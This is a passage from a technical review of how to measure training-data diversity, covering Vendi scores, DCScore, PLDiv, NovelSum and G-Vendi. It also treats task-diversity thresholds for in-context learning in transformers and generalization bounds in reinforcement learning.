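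The theorem also needs several assumptions:

- Inputs have the same distribution in every task, so only the relation between input and answer changes.
- The true representation and task functions are among those the learner can choose.
- The learner finds the lowest possible training error.
- The loss is bounded and does not jump when a prediction changes slightly.

Tripuraneni and colleagues extend the result to deep networks with tanh activation functions and linear task functions. But the bound for these networks includes a product of limits on the size of the weights in each layer. If the limit is 2 per layer, a twenty-layer network has a factor of 2¹⁹, or about 500,000. They leave open what happens in fine-tuning, where training on the new task also changes the representation. It is also unclear what the weight vectors of the "tasks" in a web-text collection would be. The theorem does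 not cover embedding-based Vendi scores or G-Vendi.

*Transformers as Algorithms* (2023) applies the definition of task diversity to *in-context learning*, in which a trained model learns a task from examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. It notes that with few training tasks and very long prompts, the error on the training tasks can approach zero while performance on new tasks improves little.

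### How many tasks a transformer needs

In-context learning allows a direct test of how the number of training tasks affects generalization. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) trained small transformers on linear regression. Each task was a vector w of eight numbers drawn from a normal distribution. A prompt contained up to 16 pairs (x, y), where y was the dot product of w and x plus noise, and the model predicted each y from its x and the pairs before it.

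For training, the researchers fixed a list of M tasks and drew one for each prompt, along with new values of x and noise. In the main comparison, every model saw 500,000 batches of 256 prompts, so changing M didn't change the amount of data. The new tasks used for testing were in-distribution because they came from the same normal distribution as the tasks on the list.

An advantage of linear regression is that we know the best possible solutions. A model that knows only the tasks on the list should estimate w as a weighted average of them:

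w̃ = Σ πᵢwᵢ, with πᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / (2σ²))

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Tasks that fit the examples in the prompt get large weights. This memorizing solution has the lowest possible training loss but does poorly on tasks that are not on the list. The best solution for all tasks is ridge regression, which uses only the examples in the prompt:

w̃ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

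The transformers closely matched the memorizing solution with up to about 64 tasks, then gradually moved towards ridge regression as the number of tasks grew. Raventós and colleagues then increased the number of prompts per task and found a threshold between 2¹⁴ (16,384) and 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks. Extra training made the models less like ridge regression just below the threshold and more like it above, even though the memorizing solution would have given a lower training loss. Additional data can therefore help or hurt performance on new tasks, depending on how many tasks it contains.

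Here the number of distinct tasks is more informative than the eigenvalues. With the cosine between task vectors as the similarity, the order-2 Vendi score is about 7.2 for 64 random tasks and 7.9 for 1,024, and it can't exceed 8 in eight dimensions. The score is therefore nearly constant over the range where extra training changes from harmful to helpful. The smallest eigenvalue also changes little there. The Vendi score would keep rising with a similarity function that treats only almost identical tasks as alike, so the failure comes from the choice of similarity, not the Vendi formula.

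The number of tasks needed depends on the setup. The threshold was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ for tasks with 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹². Penalizing large weights during training lowered the threshold but made predictions worse. The shift seems robust, since *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports it under a range of conditions in linear regression and in a balls-and-urns task.

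### Why there is a threshold

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) offers an explanation based on a different task. Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K ten-state *Markov chains*, which are tables giving the probability of every next state given the current one. A network can memorize the K tables, work out which one produced a sequence, and recall it. Or it can generalize by checking which states followed earlier occurrences of the current state in the same sequence. Gibson and colleagues traced separate circuits for these two methods inside the network.

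With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorized and never developed the generalizing circuit. Gibson and colleagues' explanation is that the circuit that predicts better early in training receives more of the training signal, and the other one stalls. They tested this by changing how fast each circuit developed. Slowing the generalizing circuit's learning roughly doubled the threshold, and making memorization easier by telling the network which chain it was seeing raised it about tenfold. The number of tasks a network needs to generalize therefore depends on how it learns as well as on the data.

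With between 94 and about 7,000 chains, the networks learned to generalize but switched to memorizing if training continued. Above 7,000, Gibson and colleagues expect the generalizing solution to last because the network can't reliably store so many tables. They extrapolated this figure from how the delay before memorization grows with the number of chains, since a finite training run can't show that a network will never memorize. Raventós and colleagues saw a similar reversal in regression, where models trained on few tasks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. A dataset that is diverse enough for a short training run may therefore not be diverse enough for a long one.

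*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) derives the exact course of training for a single layer of linear attention, a simplified transformer. For D-dimensional regression, the layer has D(D + 1) trainable weights that matter, and training on fewer prompts than that leaves some combinations of weights undetermined. But every prompt in the model has its own task, so increasing the number of tasks also increases the amount of data.

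*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) separates the effect of more tasks from the effect of more data. One experiment raised the number of training tasks from 24 to 192 while keeping the total at 1.2 million prompts. The performance gap between training tasks and new tasks narrowed both for a kernel learner, which works with fixed features, and for a feature learner, which adapts them. The feature learner's gap narrowed mainly because it got better at new tasks. The kernel learner also improved on new tasks, but its gap narrowed partly because it got worse at the training tasks.

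### How different the tasks are

The number of tasks does not measure how different they are. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on regression tasks, each defined by a ten-dimensional vector w of length 1. These vectors lie on a sphere, and training used only those within an angle φ of a fixed direction. An angle of 90° allows half the sphere, and 180° allows all of it. They drew a new task for every training prompt, so the number of tasks was not a limit.

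Below about 120°, the models did well only on tasks from the training region. Above 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, including on out-of-distribution tasks that pointed in the opposite direction from the centre of the region. With noise in the answers, the transition moved to about 135°.

In a further experiment with 480 models, Goddard and colleagues varied both the angle and the number of tasks, which ranged from 4 to 2,048. Models trained on few tasks failed even on new tasks from the training region. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow region succeeded on new tasks within that region but not outside it. To generalize to the whole sphere, a model needed both many tasks and a wide range of directions.

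Neither the smallest eigenvalue nor the share of the sphere covered explains the transition, which Goddard and colleagues found near 120° in both three and ten dimensions. Reversing the direction of w leaves the matrix wwᵀ unchanged, so half the sphere has the same average task covariance as the whole sphere, with all ten eigenvalues equal to 0.1. The smallest eigenvalue and any Vendi score based on the cosine therefore already reach their maximum at 90°, where the models still did worse outside the training region. A region of 120° covers 75% of the sphere in three dimensions but about 94% in ten, so the transition does not occur at a fixed share of the sphere.

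Goddard and colleagues have no theory of why it occurs there. The optimal predictor for the training distribution would never estimate a vector outside the training region, so the transformers generalized because they did not learn that predictor. Goddard and colleagues also cite studies in which transformers largely failed under other changes, such as test tasks at right angles to all the training tasks.

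All these experiments used small transformers and tasks that the researchers could list and compare. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a text collection into tasks. We therefore can't use these experiments to determine whether a given language model's training data are above or below a threshold.

### Bounds for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, mathematical guarantees usually depend on the number of levels. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, treat each environment as one training example. They choose a probability distribution P over *policies*, the rules by which an agent selects its actions. If the cost of a policy on each level is between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of N independent levels,

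expected cost on new levels ≤ average cost on training levels + √((KL(P‖P₀) + log(2√N/δ)) / (2N))

P₀ is a distribution over policies that one fixes before seeing the levels, and the *KL divergence* KL(P‖P₀) measures how far training has moved P from P₀. If this divergence stays constant, quadrupling the number of levels roughly halves the last term.

Majumdar and colleagues applied a tighter version of the bound to a simulated robot that had to steer among 20 to 40 cylinders. With 100 training environments, the bound guaranteed a collision rate of at most 17.8%, and the actual rate was about 8.7%. With 10,000 environments, the guaranteed maximum fell to 9.6%, while the actual rate fell only to about 8.3%.

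The guarantee was this good partly because the robot had only 50 policies to choose from. If all 50 start with equal probability, the KL divergence can't exceed log 50, or about 3.9. For a network with millions of adjustable weights, the divergence may be so large that the bound is useless. Majumdar and colleagues' second example was a robot arm that grasps objects. It used a large image network, but they trained only the last three layers. With 2,000 training objects, they could guarantee a success rate of 70.6%.

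Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a bound that shows the role of memorization more directly:

expected gap between training and new levels ≤ √(2C² · I / N)

C is the width of the range of possible returns, and I is the *mutual information* between the training levels and the policy, which is the amount of information the policy contains about those levels. If the policy stores a fixed amount of information about every level, I grows in proportion to N and the bound does not shrink as N increases. In the game CoinRun, for example, returns lie between 0 and 10, so the bound is useful only if it is below 10. With 500 training levels, this requires the policy to contain less than about 0.7 bits of information per level.

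Training can encourage memorization because an agent that recognizes a level can, for instance, jump before it sees where it will land. Bertran and colleagues trained a basic agent on 500 CoinRun levels, and its average return was 9.74 on those levels and 7.47 on new ones. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) gives a bound on the information term that is easier to estimate, based on how well the level can be identified from the agent's internal features. In *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Wang, Zheng and colleagues derive bounds for a special class of problems and find that the gap also depends on how smoothly the environment responds to changes. None of these results predicts how many levels a large network needs. In Procgen, closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels, according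 to *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

The bounds in N apply only to new levels from the same generator. Their proofs treat the training levels as a random sample, so average performance on them estimates expected performance over everything the generator produces. This reasoning doesn't depend on how varied the generator is. If it produces only straight corridors, 10,000 draws can guarantee excellent performance in straight corridors, but the agent may still fail in corridors with corners. N is also the number of draws, including repeats, so a generator with only ten possible levels can supply 10,000 independent draws. The bound remains valid because the test levels are the same ten. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise relies on independent sampling of environments and leaves weaker assumptions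 to future work.

A guarantee for test environments drawn from a different distribution than the training environments requires a limit on how much the two distributions differ. Majumdar and colleagues assume that the KL divergence between them is at most some number B, which they add to the bound. In their example, the test obstacles tended to be larger than the training obstacles, and B was 0.082. With 10,000 training environments, the bound guaranteed a collision rate of at most 18.5%, and the actual rate was about 8.0%. They could calculate B because they had written both distributions. For a robot that moves from a simulator to real kitchens, B is unknown, and it is infinite if the kitchens contain anything that the simulator can never produce. The design of the generator then matters as well as N, the number of training environments. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement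 Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) found that whether agents could play levels designed by people depended heavily on the design of the generator.

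## Tests on data whose diversity is known in advance

Researchers can check whether a score measures diversity accurately by building datasets in which they control the number of kinds of items, how common each kind is, and how the items' features are related.

### Shapes and colours

Pasarkar and Dieng ran five tests of Vendi scores of orders 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and infinity on small collections of coloured shapes. Items that shared only their shape or only their colour had a similarity of 0.5. Friedman and Dieng had earlier run three of these tests, for order 1 only.

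| What changed | How the scores responded |
|---|---|
| More classes, all equally common | Every order gave exactly the number of classes |
| More classes, some of them rare | Orders below 1 came closest to the number of classes |
| Similarity based on shape and colour together instead of one of them | Every order except infinity rose |
| Weaker correlation between shape and colour | Every order except infinity rose |
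| More variation within classes | Infinite order changed least; the others generally rose, but order 0.1 fell slightly at the last step |

No order was best in all five tests. In the test with rare classes, the order-1 score was only about 3 for a collection with four classes. A collection of twelve items in four wholly dissimilar classes, with 7, 3, 1 and 1 items, gives a similar result:

| Order | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | ∞ |
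|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi score | 3.87 | 3.39 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 1.71 |

The order-1 score of 2.93 is correct, since the effective number at order 1 is supposed to be lower when classes are unbalanced, but Pasarkar and Dieng treat it as a failure to detect a rare class. The low orders do better in this test because the true answer is defined as the number of classes. If the true answer also depended on balance, order 0.1 would fail instead.

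The infinite-order score did not reflect the changes in correlation because it depends only on the largest eigenvalue. For equal numbers of red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. With only red squares and blue circles, they are 0.5 and 0.5. The largest is 0.5 in both cases, so the score is 2.

### Leinster–Cobbold and Vendi on 53 datasets

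*Which Similarity-Sensitive Entropy (Sentropy)?* (Nguyen, Couch and colleagues, 2025) compares Leinster–Cobbold diversity with the Vendi score on 22 image datasets and 31 tables of numbers. Nobody knows the true diversity of these datasets, so the comparison shows how much the formulas differ but not which is right.

Nguyen and colleagues took 10,000 images from each image dataset and used UMAP to place them on a two-dimensional map, with similar images close together. They defined the similarity of two images as exp(−k·d), where d is their distance on the map and k is a constant. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the order-1 Leinster–Cobbold diversity was 12.5 and the Vendi score was 95.9. The two measures generally differed less for the tables, and sometimes not at all.

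Nguyen and colleagues prove that the Vendi score is never lower than the other measure at any order of 0 or more, if the similarities lie between 0 and 1 and the matrix is positive semidefinite. They interpret 12.5 as an effective number of images and 95.9 as a count of underlying patterns, which combine in different proportions to form the images. Some patterns look like digits, and others like several digits on top of each other.

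Both scores depend on k, so 12.5 is not a better score just because it is close to ten, the number of digits. Both scores approach 1 when k is very small, because all images then count as nearly identical, and approach 10,000 when k is very large. Some value of k would therefore bring the Vendi score close to ten as well.

Although the values for images differed so much, the two measures ranked the datasets almost identically. Their R², the share of the variation in one measure explained by a straight-line fit to the other, was 1.00 for images and 0.90 for tables. But when Nguyen and colleagues used a three-dimensional map, R² for images fell to 0.37. How much the choice of formula matters can therefore depend on how one prepares the data.

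Nguyen and colleagues recommend Leinster–Cobbold diversity as the default. It doesn't require computing eigenvalues, it accepts similarity functions that are not positive semidefinite, and it can be divided into diversity within and between classes. They would use the Vendi score for quantum-mechanical systems or for items best understood as mixtures of more basic elements. The Vendi score's sensitivity to correlated features is another reason to consider it for training data.

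### How many samples a score needs

Small samples make a source look less diverse than it is. Suppose a source contains 1,000 equally common types with nothing in common, so its effective number is 1,000. Random samples from it have the following average scores at order 1:

| Sample size | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number | about 93 | about 564 | about 950 |

It is fairer to compare the diversity of two sources using random subsets of equal size. Otherwise, a sample of 10,000 might seem ten times as diverse as a sample of 100, even if both came from the same source.

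The number of samples needed for a stable score depends on the similarity function. Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, calculated scores for increasingly large samples of ImageNet photographs, using 768-dimensional embeddings. The order-1 Vendi score had almost settled at 5,000 images with cosine similarity, but was still rising considerably at 20,000 with a Gaussian similarity function, exp(−d²/(2σ²)). With cosine similarity, the similarity matrix can have at most 768 nonzero eigenvalues. The Gaussian function has no such limit, so new images can keep adding small eigenvalues.

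The order-2 score nearly settled before 10,000 images with both functions, because squaring makes small eigenvalues almost irrelevant. Ospanov and Farnia also prove that order-2 scores converge for every similarity function that gives identical items a similarity of 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|V̂^(−1/2) − V^(−1/2)| ≤ √(32 log(2/δ) / n)

where V̂ is the score of n samples and V is the score of the whole source. This guarantee is loose. If V is 25, then with 10,000 samples and δ = 0.05, it only places V̂ between about 10 and 120. The experiments are better evidence that moderate samples are enough.

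For order 1 with a Gaussian function, Ospanov and Farnia propose a *truncated Vendi score*. They keep the t largest eigenvalues and add to each an equal share of the sum of the rest. The four texts about storms and soups have eigenvalues of 0.475, 0.475, 0.025 and 0.025. With t = 2, these become 0.5 and 0.5, and the score falls from 2.44 to 2. On ImageNet, the truncated score with t = 10,000 levelled off shortly after the sample reached 10,000 images.

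Two common shortcuts for large datasets estimate this truncated score. The *Nyström method* approximates the similarity matrix from t randomly chosen rows. *Random Fourier features* give each item a short vector of randomly chosen wave functions, so that dot products of these vectors approximate the Gaussian similarities. The shortcuts save computing time and produce stable values, but they do not recover the full Vendi score. Results are comparable only if they use the same t.

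A common way to estimate error bars is to redraw samples from the data with replacement, but this creates duplicates, which lower diversity scores. *One Tool, One Taste?* therefore drew 66 of its 73 websites without replacement, 1,000 times. The order-2 score ranged from 11.0 to 12.8, a narrower range than the 9.1 to 15.0 from the paper's other method.

### DCScore

*Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (2025) proposes DCScore, which measures how easily one can tell each sample from all the others. It turns the similarities Kᵢⱼ into probabilities and adds up the probabilities that each sample is matched to itself:

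DCScore = Σᵢ exp(Kᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Kᵢⱼ/τ)

The constant τ controls how much small differences count. For the four texts, DCScore is 1.51 with τ = 1, 2.92 with τ = 0.1 and almost exactly 4 with τ = 0.01. The DCScore paper describes the score as an effective number that equals n when all n samples are distinct, but this is only approximately true, and only when τ is small. With τ = 1, four completely dissimilar texts score only 1.90.

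The main test used texts from two Llama 2 language models at 21 *temperatures* from 0.2 to 1.2. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, so higher temperatures should give more varied texts. Across eight combinations of model, task and prompting method, the Spearman correlations between temperature and score were as follows:

| Measure | Lowest ρ | Highest ρ |
|---|---|---|
| DCScore | 0.978 | 0.997 |
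| Vendi score | 0.982 | 0.996 |
| Distinct-n (share of word sequences that are unique) | 0.970 | 0.994 |
| Cluster inertia | −0.114 | 0.969 |

DCScore passed the test, but so did Distinct-n, which uses no information about meaning. The test is therefore too easy to show that DCScore is better than the alternatives. DCScore's agreement with three human judges was lower, with average correlations from 0.79 to 0.90.

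DCScore is faster than the Vendi score when the Vendi score needs a full set of eigenvalues. For 64,000 short texts with a Gaussian similarity function, DCScore took 117 seconds and the Vendi score took 449. With dot products, the Vendi score was faster, taking 76 seconds compared with 112 for DCScore.

### Measures based on shape

Another approach treats the embeddings as a cloud of points and measures its shape. *Measuring Dataset Diversity from a Geometric Perspective* (Ba, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) introduces *PLDiv*, which starts with every point as its own group. Groups merge when a growing distance threshold exceeds the gap between them. PLDiv is the sum of the squared distances at which groups merge, divided by four. These distances are the link lengths in a minimum spanning tree. For the four texts, they are 0.1, 0.1 and 1, so PLDiv is 0.255, and the gap between storms and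 soups contributes 0.25 of it.

The main simulation compared eight pairs of two-dimensional point clouds with about 200 points each. In each pair, the researchers treated the cloud with extra loops, bridges or nested clusters as more diverse, though someone who thinks of diversity as the number of different items might disagree. PLDiv gave that cloud the higher score in all eight pairs, the Vendi score and the area under the magnitude curve did so in seven, and DCScore did so in three.

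*PLDiv* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) added tests closer to training data. One test replaced up to 75% of 400 instructions with close neighbours of the remaining ones. The PLDiv score followed the share of original instructions more closely than the other measures did, but it fell only from 115.5 to 92.7 as that share fell from 100% to 25%. The replacements were only moderately similar to the originals, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.1 for random pairs from the same category.

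Another test shows how easily scale can distort a comparison. The researchers reduced 3,000 points from 50 dimensions to between 2 and 32. The Pearson correlation between the score and the number of dimensions was 0.99 for PLDiv and 0.65 for the Vendi score. But keeping more dimensions also spread the points out. When the researchers held the total variance fixed, the correlations were 0.98 for PLDiv and 0.998 for the Vendi score.

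PLDiv can also use loops instead of gaps. Ba and colleagues took 90 problems with two correct solutions each and gradually replaced the steps of one solution with paraphrases of steps from the other. The loop version of PLDiv fell by 60%, the gap version by 9%, the Vendi score by 4% and DCScore by 0.7%. However, the researchers had represented each problem as two paths from the same question to the same answer, which form a loop by construction.

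PLDiv ignores exact duplicates, which put it at a disadvantage when the researchers compared it with human judgments of story endings. More than half the sets contained repeated endings, and people rated those sets as less diverse. PLDiv also grows with sample size. For image embeddings, it rose from 46.5 with 5,000 images to 232.9 with 40,000.

### A common test, and the effect of the embedding

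The researchers who developed DCScore and PLDiv chose the tests for their own measures. Su and colleagues tested 21 measures on the same data, with 10,000 items in every set, and changed variety, balance and disparity one at a time. One version used simulated vectors, and the other used Wikipedia sentences sorted by topic.

On the simulated vectors, six measures, including the order-1 Vendi score, DCScore and graph entropy, had average Spearman correlations of at least 0.9 for all three properties, with little variation between repetitions. On Wikipedia, no measure met this standard. The average correlation over the three properties was 0.88 for graph entropy, 0.85 for cluster inertia, 0.82 for nearest-neighbour distance and 0.77 for the Vendi score. The correlation for mean pairwise distance was about half as high as on the simulated vectors. The data may explain part of the decline, since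 about 18% of the sentences that Su and colleagues checked were not really about their assigned topic.

None of the measures responded to only one of the three properties, so we can't tell from a higher score alone whether the data have more topics, a better balance of topics or topics that are further apart.

Changing the embedding can also change which of two datasets appears more diverse. Suppose one dataset has news reports on fifty subjects, and another has fifty retellings of one story, from a legal summary to a nursery rhyme. The news reports would appear more diverse with an embedding of meaning, and the retellings with an embedding of style.

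Rankings can change even between embeddings meant to capture meaning. Su and colleagues encoded the same Wikipedia sets with three such models. Mean pairwise distance ordered the sets poorly by both number of topics and balance with MiniLM, but reasonably well by both with Qwen3. With E5, which is similar in size to Qwen3, it did well on balance but poorly on number of topics. One should therefore test the measure and the embedding together on a few sets of known diversity before relying on a score.

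### Why passing these tests is not enough

Su and colleagues checked only whether measures put datasets in the right order, not whether the differences affect a trained model. *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* includes a small check of this kind. Its researchers trained text classifiers on generated data, using prompts without examples (zero-shot) or with examples (few-shot):

| Prompts | Temperature | DCScore | Accuracy |
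|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.2 | 482 | 89.1% |
| Zero-shot | 0.7 | 1,745 | 89.7% |
| Zero-shot | 1.2 | 2,082 | 90.4% |
| Few-shot | 0.2 | 1,376 | 70.1% |
| Few-shot | 0.7 | 1,958 | 73.2% |
| Few-shot | 1.2 | 2,048 | 73.4% |

The researchers point out that accuracy rises with DCScore within each prompting method. But at a temperature of 0.2, the few-shot data have almost three times the DCScore of the zero-shot data, and the classifier trained on them is 19 percentage points less accurate. Across all six datasets, the Spearman correlation between DCScore and accuracy is only 0.37. Some other difference between the datasets, perhaps the quality of the labels, had a much larger effect on accuracy than diversity did.

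## Fine-tuning experiments that compare diversity measures

To keep differences in quality from hiding the effect of diversity, researchers can take all their training sets from one pool of examples. In 2025, two groups did this with language models. Both used fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, because it is cheap enough to repeat dozens or hundreds of times. The design has four steps:

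1. Collect a large pool of examples.
2. Select many subsets of equal size, using methods that make some subsets more diverse than others.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on each subset.
4. Test every model, and correlate the results with each diversity measure.

The subsets need to be the same size because larger sets usually produce better models and also get higher values on many diversity measures, so a measure could seem to predict performance merely because it grows with size. Random selection alone is not enough for step 2, since random subsets of a large pool are nearly all equally diverse. Using a common pool does not completely control for quality, because a method that looks for unusual examples may also find more badly written ones.

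The correlations also depend on how much the subsets differ. A few extremely repetitive subsets that produce terrible models can give almost any measure a high correlation, even one that can't distinguish between ordinary subsets.

### Eleven measures on one pool

Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, studied fine-tuning on examples of requests and responses, which teaches a model to follow instructions. They combined three public collections and removed short and mostly non-English texts, which left about 396,000 examples. From these they selected sets of 10,000 in several ways:

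| Method | How it selects examples |
|---|---|
| Random | Draws them at random |
| K-means | Groups the pool into clusters and takes the same number from each |
| K-Center-Greedy | Repeatedly adds the example that is farthest from everything selected so far |
| Repr Filter | Adds random examples, but rejects any that are too similar to one already selected |
| QDIT | Repeatedly adds the example that most increases facility location |
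| Farthest | Takes the examples with the largest total distance to all others |
| Duplicate | Repeats between 1 and 5,000 unique examples until the set has 10,000 |

Yang and colleagues also drew a few random sets from single collections, including two that were not in the pool. In total they fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-3-8B on 53 sets. GPT-4 then judged the models' answers in two benchmarks, MT-bench and AlpacaEval. They converted each model's two benchmark scores to standard deviations above or below the average and added them. They repeated the experiment with Qwen-2.5-7B on 25 sets.

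The table below shows how well each measure predicted performance. The Pearson correlation measures how close the relation is to a straight line, and the averages combine it with the Spearman correlation.

| Measure | Average, LLaMA | Average, Qwen | Pearson, LLaMA | Spearman, LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Partition entropy | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Radius | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
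| Cluster inertia | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Total Euclidean distance | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Vendi score | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Facility location | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Total cosine distance | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Log determinant distance | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Type-token ratio | −0.27 | −0.30 | −0.38 | −0.16 |
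| vocd-D | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.43 | −0.17 |

The *type-token ratio* is the number of distinct words in a text divided by the total number of words, and *vocd-D* is a version that corrects for length. Both fail to measure the diversity of a dataset because they are computed within each example and then averaged, so ten thousand copies of one text with a rich vocabulary get a high score. In the LLaMA experiment, the sets with a single unique example had the highest average type-token ratio.

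This comparison uses a Vendi score of order 0.5, with values around 10 million for sets of 10,000 examples. A true effective number can't exceed the number of examples, so the result of 0.78 may not apply to the standard Vendi score.

The other measures gave low scores to some subsets that produced good models. Subsets chosen by K-Center-Greedy and Farthest scored low on facility location and partition entropy, which are higher for subsets that resemble the pool. Those chosen by QDIT and K-means scored low on the distance measures because they contained many examples from crowded parts of the pool. Yang and colleagues concluded that a better measure should take both distance and crowding into account.

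### How NovelSum works

NovelSum adds up a "novelty" value for each example. Its calculation has four steps:

1. For each example j in the subset, find its ten nearest neighbours in the whole pool. The density σⱼ is 1 divided by the sum of the distances to them, so it is high in crowded regions.
2. Multiply the distance dᵢⱼ between examples i and j by the square root of σⱼ.
3. For each example i, rank the other examples in the subset from nearest to farthest, and divide each adjusted distance by its rank.
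4. Add up the results for all pairs:

NovelSum = Σᵢ Σⱼ √σⱼ · dᵢⱼ / rankᵢ(j)

Dividing by rank makes close neighbours count more. In the earlier example of two storm reports and two soup recipes, each text is 0.1 from its partner and 1 from the two others. Without the density factor, each text's novelty is 0.1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.93. If the partners were 0.5 apart instead of 0.1, the novelty would rise by 43%, while a plain sum of distances would rise by only 19%. In a set of 10,000, the nearest 100 examples receive slightly more than half of the weight. NovelSum is therefore less sensitive to far-apart examples than mean pairwise distance is. Unlike nearest-neighbour distance, it doesn't fall to 0 if every example has one copy.

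The density factor increases distances in crowded regions. Suppose the ten nearest neighbours of a maths problem are at an average distance of 0.1, and those of a travel question at 0.4. The density of the maths problem is then four times as high, so distances to it count double. Yang and colleagues argue that maths and code are crowded because embeddings place such texts close together even when they contain different information. But a region may also be crowded because thousands of users made the same request, in which case the density factor would exaggerate the diversity of repetitive examples.

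Removing the weighting by rank lowers the average correlation for LLaMA from 0.97 to 0.55, and removing the density factor lowers it to 0.91. Adjusting too strongly for density, by multiplying by σⱼ instead of its square root, also lowers the correlation, to 0.76 for LLaMA and 0.37 for Qwen.

### Is the 0.97 believable?

Yang and colleagues designed NovelSum after seeing which measures failed on the LLaMA sets and then tested it on the same sets, so it was almost guaranteed some advantage over the older measures. The square root was also the best of the nine density adjustments they report for these sets.

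Another concern is that duplicates fill 24 of the LLaMA sets. The worst of these averaged −6.36 in performance, while all other types of set averaged between −0.14 and 1.35. The paper also gives two different scores, −1.35 and 0.05, for LLaMA sets with 100 unique examples. The detailed results add up to 53 sets only if they include three that were selected by maximizing NovelSum, but Yang and colleagues say they left those three out of the correlations.

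We can avoid the duplicates by using the published averages for all the other selection methods and sources. This gives the following Spearman correlations with performance:

| Averages compared | NovelSum | Partition entropy | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, all 12 types of set without duplicates | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| LLaMA, only the 7 types from the mixed pool | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
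| Qwen, all 10 types of set without duplicates | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

NovelSum's lead over the older measures grows without the duplicates, so they don't explain it. But the first and last rows include sets from single collections, which may differ in quality, and the middle row has only seven values, all between 1.05 and 1.35.

The Qwen experiment partly addresses the problem of designing and testing a measure on the same data. It used a different model, and NovelSum still had the highest correlation with its settings unchanged. But the pool, most of the selection methods and both benchmarks were the same. NovelSum also needs a suitable embedding. When Yang and colleagues replaced embeddings from the model they were fine-tuning with embeddings from BERT, an older model, the correlation for Qwen fell from 0.90 to 0.64.

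Using NovelSum to select new data tests the measure better than correlation does, because the selected sets did not influence its design. Yang and colleagues built sets by repeatedly adding the example with the highest novelty, a method they call NovelSelect. Models trained on these sets made modest gains on two benchmarks. Over three runs, they scored 6.47 on MT-bench, compared with 6.33 for the best existing methods and 6.18 for random selection. On AlpacaEval they scored 78.1%, compared with 75.5% for random selection.

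### From influence to G-Vendi

NovelSum still judges examples by their embeddings. Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, instead compare what the examples would teach a model. Let g(z) be the loss gradient of a training example z, and suppose that the model takes one small training step of size η on it. The loss on a test example z′ then falls by approximately

η · g(z) · g(z′)

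where the dot between the two gradients is the dot product. An example therefore helps most on test cases whose gradients point in a similar direction. If we knew the test cases, we could select training examples with matching gradients. If we don't, Jung and colleagues suggest selecting training examples whose gradients point in many different directions, so that some of them are likely to help with any given test case.

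They turn this idea into a score, *G-Vendi*, as follows:

1. Run each example through a small existing model, called the proxy, and compute the gradient of the loss on the answer. The proxy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has about half a billion parameters, so each gradient is a list of about half a billion numbers.
2. Divide the gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts.
3. Multiply it by a matrix of random +1s and −1s to reduce it to 1,024 numbers. This *random projection* approximately preserves the dot products between gradients, up to a constant factor.
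4. Calculate the order-1 Vendi score of the shortened gradients.

Like any Vendi score based on short vectors, this one can't exceed the vectors' length, which is 1,024 here, although Jung and colleagues describe it as unbounded. The limit probably made little difference in their experiments, where typical scores were around 100 or lower.

The influence argument supports gradient diversity in general better than it supports this formula. If two examples have exactly opposite gradients, training on one undoes the effect of training on the other. The eigenvalues of their similarity matrix are 1 and 0, so the pair has a Vendi score of 1, the same as two identical examples. Dividing each gradient by its length also removes information, since an example the model already answers perfectly has almost no gradient but counts as much as one it gets wrong. The approximation also holds only for one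 small step, and fine-tuning takes many.

### More than 300 training runs

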